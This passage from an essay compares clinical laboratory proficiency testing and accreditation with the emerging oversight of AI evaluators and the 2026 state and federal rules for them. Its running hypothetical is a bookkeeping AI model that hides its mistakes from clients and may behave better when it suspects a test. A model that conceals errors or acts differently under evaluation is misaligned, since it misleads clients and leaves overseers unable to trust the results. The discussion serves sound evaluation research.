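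Rej attributes the rise to some laboratories dropping the tests and the rest improving. He doesn't say how much each contributed, but dropping out can have a large effect. Suppose 100 laboratories took part in the first LH round, the 19 that failed averaged 40%, and the other 81 averaged 89.5%. The overall average would be 80.1%. If 13 of the failing laboratories then dropped the test and all other scores stayed the same, the average would rise by 6 points to 86.1%. That rise is more than half of the actual increase.

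Patients can still benefit when a weak laboratory stops running a test, provided their blood goes to a better one. But the weak laboratory may instead keep testing their blood with waived tests, which inspectors don't routinely check. *The Quality of Proficiency Testing* (Westgard, 2008) quotes GAO's suspicion that failures fell among doctors' offices partly because some problem laboratories had switched to waived tests.

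CAP's data cover a longer period. *The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995) reports that laboratories in one CAP programme got 7.4% of routine chemistry samples wrong in their first year and 5.6% in their fourth. For common immunology tests, the error rate fell from 8.4% in the first year to 4.9% after more than four years. For measurements of medicines in the blood, however, it rose for three years before it fell.

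A laboratory in its fourth year of proficiency testing also has newer instruments than it had in its first, so CAP's statisticians tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Among laboratories followed from 1987 to 1993, results improved significantly over time in all four specialties analysed, but experience had no significant effect. Between 1991 and 1993, when the analysis included several times as many laboratories, experience had a significant effect in all four. Experience probably helps, but much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

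Federal scores rose even faster. CMS reports that the share of scores showing no failures rose from 69.4% in 1995, the first year with complete data under CLIA, to 87.4% in 1996. CMS links this rise to the programme's start-up, and laboratories were probably still learning how to handle the samples and fill in the forms. CMS nevertheless used these scores to measure its progress towards a goal called "Improve laboratory testing accuracy".

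The later figures are less consistent. According to the GAO report that Westgard quotes, the share of all laboratories with at least one failure fell from about 12% in 1998 to 7% in 2003. Yet among the laboratories that CAP inspected, which were mostly in hospitals, the share rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

Some foreign studies can rule out dropouts as the explanation. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* follows eleven laboratories that stayed in the Italian programme, and their results improved significantly. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* (Cherie, Deress and colleagues, 2024) follows three Ethiopian hospitals, whose failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022. However, one of the factors most strongly linked to failure was reporting a result without the appropriate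 unit. A laboratory that starts reporting the right unit will score better even if its measurements are no more accurate.

Other improvements should help patients too, because a laboratory that repairs a faulty analyser after a failed round will also measure its patients' blood more accurately. Peterson and colleagues describe a CAP study in which directors investigated repeated failures. In half of the investigations, the directors found and corrected a problem with an instrument, a method or another technical part of the testing. They attributed the failure to the proficiency test's format or materials in only 4.4%.

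### Accredited laboratories usually score better

Lawson and colleagues also compared CAP-accredited laboratories with laboratories that only took CAP's proficiency tests. The table gives the percentage of unacceptable results.

| Specialty | Accredited, 1991 | Others, 1991 | Accredited, 1994 | Others, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.36 | 2.62 | 0.74 | 1.71 |
| Bacteriology | 4.37 | 7.60 | 2.94 | 4.52 |
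| Immunology, numerical results | 2.01 | 3.10 | 1.50 | 2.83 |
| Immunology, yes-or-no results | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 1.01 |

Accredited laboratories did better than unaccredited ones in every specialty and every year. By 1994, unaccredited laboratories had more than twice the error rate of accredited ones in chemistry. But the difference was only about one result in a hundred, and a laboratory with the average error rate of either group would pass more than 99% of its rounds. Unaccredited laboratories also improved considerably.

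The main difficulty is self-selection. Laboratories choose whether to seek CAP accreditation, and a well-funded laboratory with a conscientious director is more likely to seek it and would probably score well without it. Lawson and colleagues say their studies were not designed to find the cause of the difference, and they list the director and general attention to quality among the possible causes.

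Their other results give more reason to suspect self-selection. Laboratories in a separate CAP programme for comparing daily controls also did better on proficiency tests for glucose, potassium and a liver enzyme, though not for phosphorus. Both programmes may work, or good laboratories may sign up for more programmes. Hospital size also matters. In data from 1988 to 1990, accredited laboratories did better overall, but in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds the difference was not significant on any of the four measures. These small hospitals made up 12% of the accredited group and 37% of the others, so a comparison that ignores size partly compares large hospitals with small ones.

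CAP also had an interest in the result, because it accredited the laboratories, ran the proficiency tests and supplied the data. That doesn't make the figures wrong. But the outcome was still a test score, and CAP's inspectors check that laboratories follow up poor scores, so accreditation could make laboratories better at proficiency tests in particular.

Government studies from the early 1970s found less of an effect. *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics* (Finkel and Rowen, 1973) detected no change in average accuracy under CLIA 1967. It also found that licensed laboratories performed about equally well whether or not they belonged to other accreditation or testing programmes. The licensed laboratories' results became more consistent with one another over the two years. Results from laboratories that took the tests voluntarily also became more consistent,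 often to a greater degree, so the licensing law can't explain all of the improvement.

A companion survey of about 1,000 laboratories came closer to a natural experiment, because CLIA 1967 applied only to laboratories that took specimens across state lines. *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States* (Finkel and Miller, 1973) reported that federally licensed laboratories misidentified 7.6% of bacteria, compared with 16.5% for other large laboratories, but did no better in chemistry or haematology. Finkel and Miller concluded that federal proficiency testing had considerably improved microbiology and done little for the other fields. This is plausible, but all the laboratories were volunteers, and nobody had compared the two groups before the law took effect.

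Outside the United States, many laboratories seek accreditation under ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, but the evidence that it makes results more accurate is mixed. Tack, Schuuring and colleagues (2018), in *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality*, used European Society of Pathology proficiency tests in which laboratories had to find genetic changes in tumours that determine which drugs will work. For the gene EGFR, laboratories accredited under ISO 15189 or a comparable standard made 45% fewer analysis errors. For the gene NRAS, they made about half as many errors in the first two years of testing, but the difference was later no longer significant. Tack and colleagues think that accredited laboratories are better at introducing new tests.

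For two other genes, ALK and ROS1, accreditation was not significantly linked to the overall score or to analysis errors. With one ROS1 method, accredited laboratories failed to get a usable result more than twice as often as the others. The number of years a laboratory had been accredited also made no difference to its KRAS and NRAS results, although one might expect more years to help if accreditation itself improved the work. Practice had a more consistent effect, with KRAS errors falling by 28% for each step up in the number of samples a laboratory tested per year.

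Two Asian studies had different results. *Status of Quality Control for Laboratory Tests of Medical Institutions in Korea* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites a four-year Korean study in which accredited laboratories did significantly better on every general chemistry test. In Shanghai, *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing* found no significant difference for a genetic test, but nearly all the laboratories did well, which left little room for a difference. Korea also has a severe selection problem because proficiency testing is voluntary there. Over ten years, all of the largest hospitals took part, compared with an average of only 1.9% of the clinics that did laboratory tests.

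Reviews of accreditation for whole hospitals don't resolve the question. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) described the evidence that accreditation is effective as sparse, and *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare* (Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson, 2023) still found inconsistent results.

### What happens to patients' results

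To find out whether proficiency scores reflect ordinary work, New York retested samples from real patients. During annual inspections of more than 200 laboratories, Rej and his colleagues took leftover serum from two patients at each laboratory whose results it had already reported. They froze the serum, measured it again by a reference method, and compared the new results with the reported ones. No laboratory could have given these samples special handling, because it had tested them before they were chosen.

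One study compared laboratories' proficiency results with their routine testing for theophylline, an asthma drug that becomes toxic not far above the useful dose. Every laboratory whose proficiency results predicted poor routine work did poor routine work. Of those whose results predicted acceptable work, 94% did acceptable work, so a good score was strong evidence of reliable testing. The other 6% were giving patients unreliable results despite their good scores.

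The other study found that patients' cholesterol results were on average 1.47% too high, the same error as in the proficiency tests. About 88% of the patients' results were within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% in proficiency tests. Even so, about one specimen in 15 was placed in the wrong risk category (4.4% too low and 2.4% too high).

These results are more encouraging than those for lead, where laboratories got blind samples wrong about four times as often as open ones. But theophylline and cholesterol are stable and have good reference methods, so they are among the easier analytes to check. The studies also show only that proficiency tests can measure the quality of routine work, not that taking part improves it.

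An accreditor could check AI evaluators in a similar way if developers kept the models. Suppose an evaluator reports that the bookkeeping assistant hides its mistakes in 14 of 200 tasks, or 7%. The accreditor gets the same version of the model, runs each task ten times and has careful graders read the replies. If they find a rate of 12%, the evaluator's graders probably missed some lies, because a sound evaluation would find 14 or fewer cases by chance only about 2% of the time. But the accreditor would have no reference method, so if the tasks failed to bring out the model's deception, both the accreditor and the evaluator would underestimate it.

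The American system has not been proven to make patients' results more accurate. Peterson and colleagues concluded in 2008 that "no single study" unequivocally shows that taking part in proficiency testing reduces errors in patients' results. Their judgement carries more weight because their working group included people from several proficiency-testing providers, who had reason to want evidence of a benefit. They also reported that laboratory professionals broadly agreed that the tests help.

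Some later papers make stronger claims. *Quality assurance for HIV point-of-care testing and treatment monitoring assays* calls the evidence that participation improves testing "strong", but most of the evidence it describes is that proficiency scores rose as laboratories in dozens of countries took part for longer. The Italian study likewise infers from its eleven laboratories' scores that their clinical testing improved. The inference is reasonable, but nobody retested patients' sweat samples to check it.

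A few studies include measures more directly related to patient care. *Implementation of the laboratory quality management system (ISO 15189)* describes a hospital laboratory in Tanzania before and after it adopted the standard. Rejected samples fell from 7.2% to 1.2%, and contaminated blood cultures from 16% to 4%. A contaminated culture can lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for an infection the patient doesn't have, so reducing contamination is a real benefit. But the study covers only one laboratory and has no comparison group. The laboratory was also doing badly before it adopted the standard, with a score of 50% for its biochemistry section, far below what American laboratories averaged even in the early 1990s.

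### Errors that proficiency testing misses

Errors of analysis, the kind that proficiency testing can catch, made up only 13.5% of the Dutch incident reports. Mahkorn cites an American figure of 7.3%, with 45.5% of errors occurring before the analysis and 47.2% after it. The two sources' figures for errors after the analysis differ widely, probably because they counted different things, but analysis accounts for a small share of the errors in both. If proficiency testing halved the errors made during analysis, the total would fall by about 7% on the Dutch figures and 4% on Mahkorn's. The benefit to patients could be larger, since analytical errors more often caused serious harm in the Dutch study.

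Some laboratories also use proficiency testing to find problems that arise before the analysis, such as badly stored samples or poorly trained staff. Earley, Astles and Breckenridge surveyed American laboratories in 2013 for *Practices and Perceived Value of Proficiency Testing in Clinical Laboratories* and found that 48% used it this way, while 86% used it to find problems in the analysis itself.

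Inspection can cover more of the process, as the fall in rejected samples in Tanzania suggests. But regulation can also create errors outside the analysis. Mahkorn describes a study of doctors' practices in which 75% of the problems with laboratory tests involved tests sent to an outside laboratory. Five of the ten problems that significantly affected patients arose because a specimen was late or lost. If CLIA led a doctor to send out a test that the office used to do, the analysis might have been more accurate, but the patient might also have been more likely to get no result. The study doesn't show how often that happened, and outside laboratories may have had more problems partly because they did more of the tests.

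### Costs and lost access

Mahkorn cites the government's estimate of more than a billion dollars a year for all office testing, and a Texas Medical Association estimate that the law added an average of $10,000 a year per office laboratory and $36,000 for one three-person practice. An office that tested only occasionally for glandular fever had to run two controls with each test, which tripled the cost. These figures come from opponents of the law, and the association represented the doctors who had to pay.

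Some patients lost access to quick tests. According to a 1994 article that Mahkorn cites, almost a quarter of paediatricians had stopped, or planned to stop, testing for strep throat in their offices because of CLIA. The government left the cost of extra visits and delayed treatment out of its estimate, although it warned in its analysis that higher prices might make it harder for poor and uninsured people to get care. The growth of waived testing has since restored some of this access.

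Opinions about value depend on who is asked. In a 1994 survey that Mahkorn quotes, about two in three laboratory workers thought CLIA had failed to improve patient care. In Earley and colleagues' survey, 65% of laboratories said proficiency testing was worth its cost. Better evidence that laboratories value the testing is that 77% of respondents not accredited by CAP bought proficiency tests that CLIA didn't require, though many did so to satisfy another accreditor. Only 769 of the 37,216 laboratories invited gave valid answers, and hospitals, which tend to favour proficiency testing, were heavily overrepresented.

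### A study that could settle it

There is good evidence that proficiency testing exposes some bad laboratories and prompts repairs, and moderate evidence that accredited laboratories do slightly better work. The evidence that either programme makes patients' results more accurate is weak, and the evidence that the gain is worth the money is weaker still. Some benefit is likely, because laboratories also use the repaired instruments to test patients' samples, but nobody knows how large it is.

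When CLIA brought doctors' offices into proficiency testing in the early 1990s, it created a chance to measure whether the testing makes results more accurate. But most of the offices had no scores from before they joined, and the government did not collect patients' samples for retesting. By the time data existed, the only laboratories outside proficiency testing left for comparison were those that ran only the simplest tests.

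Peterson and colleagues called for studies that follow the same laboratories for years and compare their proficiency results with their routine work. Such studies would deal with dropouts, but they couldn't separate the effect of the tests from that of better instruments. To do that, researchers would need to choose at random which laboratories join first.

Waived laboratories would be the best place to test whether proficiency testing makes results more accurate, because they are still exempt from it. Peterson and colleagues recommended making them take proficiency tests, which would require Congress to change the law. In a trial, half of a group of volunteer sites could start proficiency testing a year before the other half. Each site would keep a spare tube from every patient tested for cholesterol, and researchers would measure a random sample of the tubes by a reference method, as New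 York did. They would do this before any site started proficiency testing and again at the end of the year.

If 10% of patients' results were badly wrong without proficiency testing and 8% with it, a study would need about 3,200 samples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Samples from the same site tend to share the same faults, so the number needed might be closer to 6,000 per group, or ten samples from each of 600 sites. The two groups would then include 1,200 of the roughly 200,000 sites with waivers.

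## Does an accurate result mean what its user takes it to mean?

A trial of that kind would measure accuracy, but an accurate cholesterol result helps a patient only because high cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease. Laboratories have sold tests whose results had no such link to the patient's health.

About 18% of women of European ancestry carry a certain variant of KRAS, a gene that helps control cell growth. A study of 320 women with ovarian cancer and 328 without it linked the variant to a higher risk of the disease. Based on findings like this, a laboratory sold PreOvar, a test for the variant.

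Hollestelle, van der Baan and colleagues (2016), in *No clinical utility of KRAS variant rs61764370 for ovarian or breast cancer*, checked the claim with data from 140,012 women. Reading the variant was relatively easy. As a quality check, they excluded any variant for which more than 2% of duplicate samples gave different results. They then compared 15,357 women with ovarian cancer to 30,816 without it. By their figures, about 17% of the patients and 18% of the other women carried the variant. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no difference, was 0.99 for ovarian cancer and 0.98 for breast cancer. The variant did not predict survival either.

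Some of the earlier findings came from tiny groups, such as 23 women with mutations in BRCA1, a gene that strongly affects cancer risk. Researchers who compare enough small groups will find a difference by chance. Even Hollestelle and colleagues got one statistically significant result from more than thirty comparisons, and it linked the variant to a *lower* risk of one rare type of ovarian cancer. *The role of KRAS rs61764370 in invasive epithelial ovarian cancer* (2011) had already called it unwarranted to use the variant to predict risk, but the test was still on sale in 2015.

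PreOvar shows the difference between *analytical validity*, whether a test measures its analyte correctly, and *clinical validity*, whether the result is evidence about the patient's condition. A third standard, *clinical utility*, is whether using the test leaves patients better off.

A test can meet the first two standards without meeting the third. *KIF6 p.Trp719Arg Testing to Assess Risk of Coronary Artery Disease* (Allingham-Hawkins, Lea and Levine, 2010) applied all three to another genetic test, which a laboratory sold as a guide to heart disease risk and to the benefit of statins. One study reported that its method detected the variant 97.9% of the time, though the laboratory may have used a different method. Four studies suggested that statins helped carriers much more than other people, but all four came from researchers associated with the test's developer. Nobody had studied whether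 patients who took the test did better. If the finding about statins was wrong, a doctor who trusted the test might withhold a useful drug from the 40% to 50% of patients without the variant.

### When most positives are wrong

Clinical validity also depends on who takes the test. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. Patients usually want to know something else, which is how likely they are to have the condition if they test positive. This is the test's *positive predictive value*:

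(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

*Prevalence* is the share of the people tested who have the condition. The table shows what happens when 100,000 people take a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
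| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

The 999 false positives in the first row need not be laboratory errors. If 1% of healthy people have the marker that the test detects, 91% of the people who test positive will not have the condition, even if the laboratory measures the marker perfectly.

Doctors can reduce this problem by testing only people at higher risk, or by confirming a positive result with a second test. If the second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first test's, 91% of people who test positive twice have the condition. A second test for the same marker would add almost nothing, because the same healthy people would test positive again.

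### The gap between two regulators

CLIA covers analytical validity. The FDA reviews test kits for both analytical and clinical validity before manufacturers sell them. A *laboratory-developed test*, which a laboratory designs and uses itself, has mostly not had to go through FDA review.

According to COLA's *inSights INTO Lab Developed Tests* (2015), the FDA gained authority over diagnostic devices in 1976 but generally chose not to enforce its rules on laboratory-developed tests. At the time, most were simple tests that served local patients or detected rare diseases. Large companies now sell such tests widely for common diseases such as breast cancer. CLIA inspectors review a laboratory's evidence of a new test's analytical performance only at the next routine inspection, which may come more than a year after patients start using the results. CLIA does not require inspectors to check whether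 the analyte predicts the disease (clinical validity), though some private accreditors do require evidence of this.

In 2014 the FDA announced plans to close the gap, and the next year it published 20 cases of tests that it said had harmed patients or might have. One was PreOvar, and another was OvaSure, a blood test for early ovarian cancer. The FDA said OvaSure's laboratory had overstated the test's predictive value. The Ovarian Cancer National Alliance, a patient group, welcomed the FDA's report and warned that a false positive can lead a woman to have her ovaries removed needlessly.

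The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) replied that FDA oversight might have prevented harm in only a few of the 20 cases. Some involved analytical errors, such as a badly calibrated vitamin D test, which are CLIA's responsibility. In others, doctors had misused a sound test. The association agreed that OvaSure lacked validity, but wanted a modernised CLIA, with outside medical experts, to stop such tests. It also pointed out that a national panel on preventive care recommended against screening for prostate cancer with the PSA test, which the FDA had approved. FDA approval therefore doesn't guarantee clinical utility.

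Some of the association's other arguments are weaker. It said that eight false positives in at least 50,000 Lyme disease tests meant that only 0.016% of results were falsely positive. But this treats every other positive as correct, and the association says in the same passage that false positives are common. It also argued that PreOvar could do little harm because doctors should know that a carrier's risk would still be low. That assumes doctors and patients won't act on a result that the laboratory sold as a measure of cancer risk.

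Laboratories also objected to the cost. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, quoted by COLA, said that some tests for rare diseases would never earn enough to pay for FDA review, leaving patients with no test at all. The objection is serious, although the FDA's 2014 plan would have continued to spare tests for rare diseases from this review. Laboratory managers interviewed by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) also worried about cost and innovation, but generally agreed that well-designed FDA oversight could make patients safer.

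Expanding CLIA would require CMS to judge clinical validity. In a joint statement with the FDA, CMS (2024) rejected the idea. It said that it lacked the expertise to make sure tests work, and that a second system would duplicate the FDA's.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a final rule that, according to the Federal Register, added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter for patients, describes a court brief that defended the rule on the grounds that laboratory-developed tests had become more common and more complex.

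The two associations and a laboratory company sued (Law, 2025, *FDA scraps ‘Final Rule’ classifying LDTs as medical devices*). On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The court found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, and the agency did not appeal (AABB, 2025, *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule*). The ruling was about the FDA's powers, so it didn't settle whether patients need the protection. The FDA removed the ten words on 19 September 2025, which restored the old policy of not enforcing the device rules, according to Clinical Lab Products.

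The gap had therefore reopened by the start of 2026. That July, CMS and CDC requested comments on CLIA, the route laboratories prefer. But CLIA's performance standards cover only analytical performance, so a laboratory could meet them all and still sell a test like PreOvar.

### What does a 7% rate predict?

Suppose the bookkeeping evaluator runs its 200 tasks many times, its graders agree on nearly every reply, and it keeps finding that the assistant hides mistakes about 7% of the time. The assistant's clients will probably take the figure to mean that the assistant will deceive them in 7% of their jobs.

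But every test task had an invoice missing. If only one real job in 70 has a missing invoice, and the assistant behaves the same way in those jobs and never hides mistakes in others, it will deceive clients in 0.1% of jobs. The real rate could also be higher than 7%, because the evaluator may not have thought of every reason clients give the assistant to hide mistakes, or because the assistant may behave better when it suspects a test.

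Low prevalence also makes a grader's flags less reliable. Suppose an automatic grader has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for deceptive replies. In the test, where 7% of replies are deceptive, 88% of the replies it flags are deceptive. If the developer uses the same grader to monitor real jobs, where the rate is 0.1%, only 9% of the flagged replies are deceptive. The grader would flag about 1.1% of replies, eleven times the true rate of deception, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

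AI evaluators first have to ask whether the property they name exists as a single thing, a question that rarely arises for glucose. Psychologists call the property a test is meant to measure a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* if its score reflects that property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, one number per model should predict its answers well, but several separate dimensions predicted held-out answers far better. A single HarmBench score may therefore be like an average of a patient's glucose and sodium, which a doctor could not interpret even if the laboratory calculated it precisely.

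Another check is whether different tests of the same property agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often produced only weakly related rankings. At least some of them must be measuring something else, but the comparison can't show which, because none is known to be right. Recent commercial releases often report only one benchmark for bias, so readers can't see whether another would have ranked the models differently.

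Some benchmark questions are also little like the situations that people care about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks which of two patients, one slim and one obese, has had healthy habits recently. A model may learn not to guess from a patient's weight in such a question and still give obese patients worse advice when they describe real symptoms.

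These problems often start when researchers design the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, many of which used unclear or disputed definitions of what they measured. In the review, 27% of the benchmarks included some material chosen because it was convenient to collect.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing a safety assessment on models that have been deliberately given a known dangerous tendency. If the assessment detects that tendency often enough, in varied situations and with different surrounding software, it has at least some construct validity. This would be useful evidence, although planted tendencies can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It wouldn't show how often a commercial model misbehaves with its users.

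### Following models into use

The equivalent of a clinical validity study would compare a model's test results with what it does after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for OpenAI's models. The company's usual difficult prompts predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common about as well as chance. The bookkeeping tasks resemble those prompts in that the evaluator wrote them to provoke the behaviour. Replaying real conversations predicted this much better, but the estimated rate could still be five times too high or too low. With an error that large, an estimate of 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 35%.

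Evidence from other developers is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A good score therefore does not rule out harm, but it could still be useful if higher-scoring models gave fewer unsafe answers. The report also cites work in which error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which is stronger evidence against relying on the scores.

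Users may not make these distinctions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that companies naturally take a good benchmark score to mean that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) is ready for use. But a single recurring fault can make an agent useless for a particular job even as its overall score rises. Kalkar and colleagues recommend continuing checks after release, using data on incidents and real use.

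Proficiency testing cannot replace that follow-up, because it checks only analytical validity. If a provider had sent five DNA samples to the laboratory that sold PreOvar, the laboratory could have read the KRAS variant correctly in all five and scored 100%, but its customers would have known no more about their risk of cancer. Likewise, an AI evaluator could identify every model with a planted behaviour in a round, and its 7% figure might still be a poor guide to how often the bookkeeping assistant deceives its clients.

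## Who oversees AI evaluators in 2026, and what have they taken from laboratories?

Laboratories have to show that they measure accurately, but US law does not yet require this of AI evaluators. Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws on outside evaluation between May and September 2026. These laws deal mainly with evaluators' independence, expertise and paperwork, and none requires a test of how often an evaluator is right.

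### Three states

California's SB 813 lets the state approve AI evaluators, which it calls *independent verification organisations*. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims. A developer may pay its evaluator at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

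The agency must also write procedures for suspending evaluators. Possible grounds include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, and conduct that casts doubt on an evaluator's competence. Consistently wrong results might count as such conduct, but the act sets up no way to discover them. The agency could fill this gap by adding a proficiency test to its criteria, which the act does not prohibit.

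Approval is voluntary, and developers don't have to hire an approved evaluator. Starting in January 2029, a stricter companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or conducts the AI audits it covers to register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will need registration to work, as laboratories need a CLIA certificate, but the official summary mentions only fees and information, not an examination. The law also lets people report an auditor's misconduct to the agency and bars auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their staff. Cummings wanted similar protection for laboratory workers after the Maryland General case.

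Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire outside auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The yearly audits start in 2028. They apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

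Developers choose their own auditors, and no public body approves the auditors. The Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced AI models, and bars financial interests between auditor and developer. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but six months before the law passed, *Frontier AI Auditing* found no accepted, detailed criteria for advanced AI. Until such criteria exist, auditors will probably rely on general rules about evidence and record-keeping.

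The Illinois audit is also closer to an inspection of the developer than to an evaluation of its models. The auditor reports whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. If the company behind the bookkeeping assistant were large enough to need an audit, the auditor could complete it without measuring how often the assistant hides mistakes. Developers may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, which could leave little evidence for anyone who later checks the auditor's work.

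Connecticut will run a pilot program for approving AI evaluators from October 2027 to March 2031, under what is now the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five evaluators, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the metrics, target levels and methods it will use to decide whether a model meets that definition. A developer whose model passes can sometimes use the result as evidence when a private party sues over harm the model caused.

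The department can withdraw approval if an evaluator's process proves ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the kind of harm the evaluator was supposed to guard against and that harm reflects a serious weakness in the evaluator's methods. The second ground checks evaluators against real outcomes, which CLIA's proficiency tests don't do, but it works slowly. If a careless evaluator has approved ten models, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing noticeable harm within a year, there is a 60% chance that none of them does, so the evaluator would probably go unnoticed that year. Checking for harm also can't reveal when an evaluator wrongly fails a safe model.

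The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. With at most five evaluators, it may have very few harmful incidents to learn from by then.

### The bill in Congress

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people.

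To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods and its staff's qualifications. Commerce would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the evaluator assesses reach an acceptable level of risk control. As written, this standard is demanding, because Commerce would have to judge whether the methods work as well as whether the staff are qualified. But the bill doesn't require applicants to try their methods on a model whose risks are already known. Officials would judge a written plan, much as CMS compares an accreditor's written requirements with its own.

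Commerce could order extra assessments at any time to "reproduce or validate" an evaluator's findings. This is the closest thing in the bill to a validation survey of a laboratory. The bill sets no minimum number of these checks and doesn't require a different evaluator to do them, so the original evaluator could repeat a flawed method and would probably get the same wrong answer.

Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out not to control their risks adequately, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. GAO would report every year on the number of licensed evaluators, their capacity and their independence, but the bill doesn't require it to study their accuracy.

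Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The argument for immunity is that few organisations would take the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful, which matters more when nobody regularly tests the evaluators' results.

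| Scheme | Who approves evaluators | Main evidence | Test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, methods, independence | None required, though the agency could add one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Competence, no financial ties | None |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Methods, risk targets, staff qualifications | None before approval; later harm can count against the evaluator |
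| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Detailed plan, independence from the industry | None before licensing; later failures can cost the licence |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), published in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast in mid-September, reported that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as only introduced. They also describe an earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would have given licensing mainly to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ohio has a bill for a voluntary licence, and Virginia has ordered a study of whether the idea is feasible.

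Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to an October report by The Next Web.

### Arrangements without a law

In December 2025, evaluators published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for their own work. Such conditions can help an evaluator refuse a job it cannot do properly. Kalkar and colleagues cite other researchers' reports that developers have withheld information and demanded results in very little time. They also endorse a rule from Stosz and colleagues that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

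*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same problem in more detail. Developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper recommends standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing.

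It also proposes four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they would know enough to rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The levels are useful for judging how much the auditor took on trust, but not how often the auditor's methods give the right answer, which depends on the tests as well as on access.

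*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve that body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them "employee-like" access to models before release. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that disputes over publishing findings already threatened the evaluators' independence.

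The technicians at Maryland General showed the value of daily access, but they depended on the hospital for their jobs, and an evaluator who relies on a company for access could come under similar pressure. Friendship may also influence evaluators, because the pool of qualified people is small and many of them share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff.

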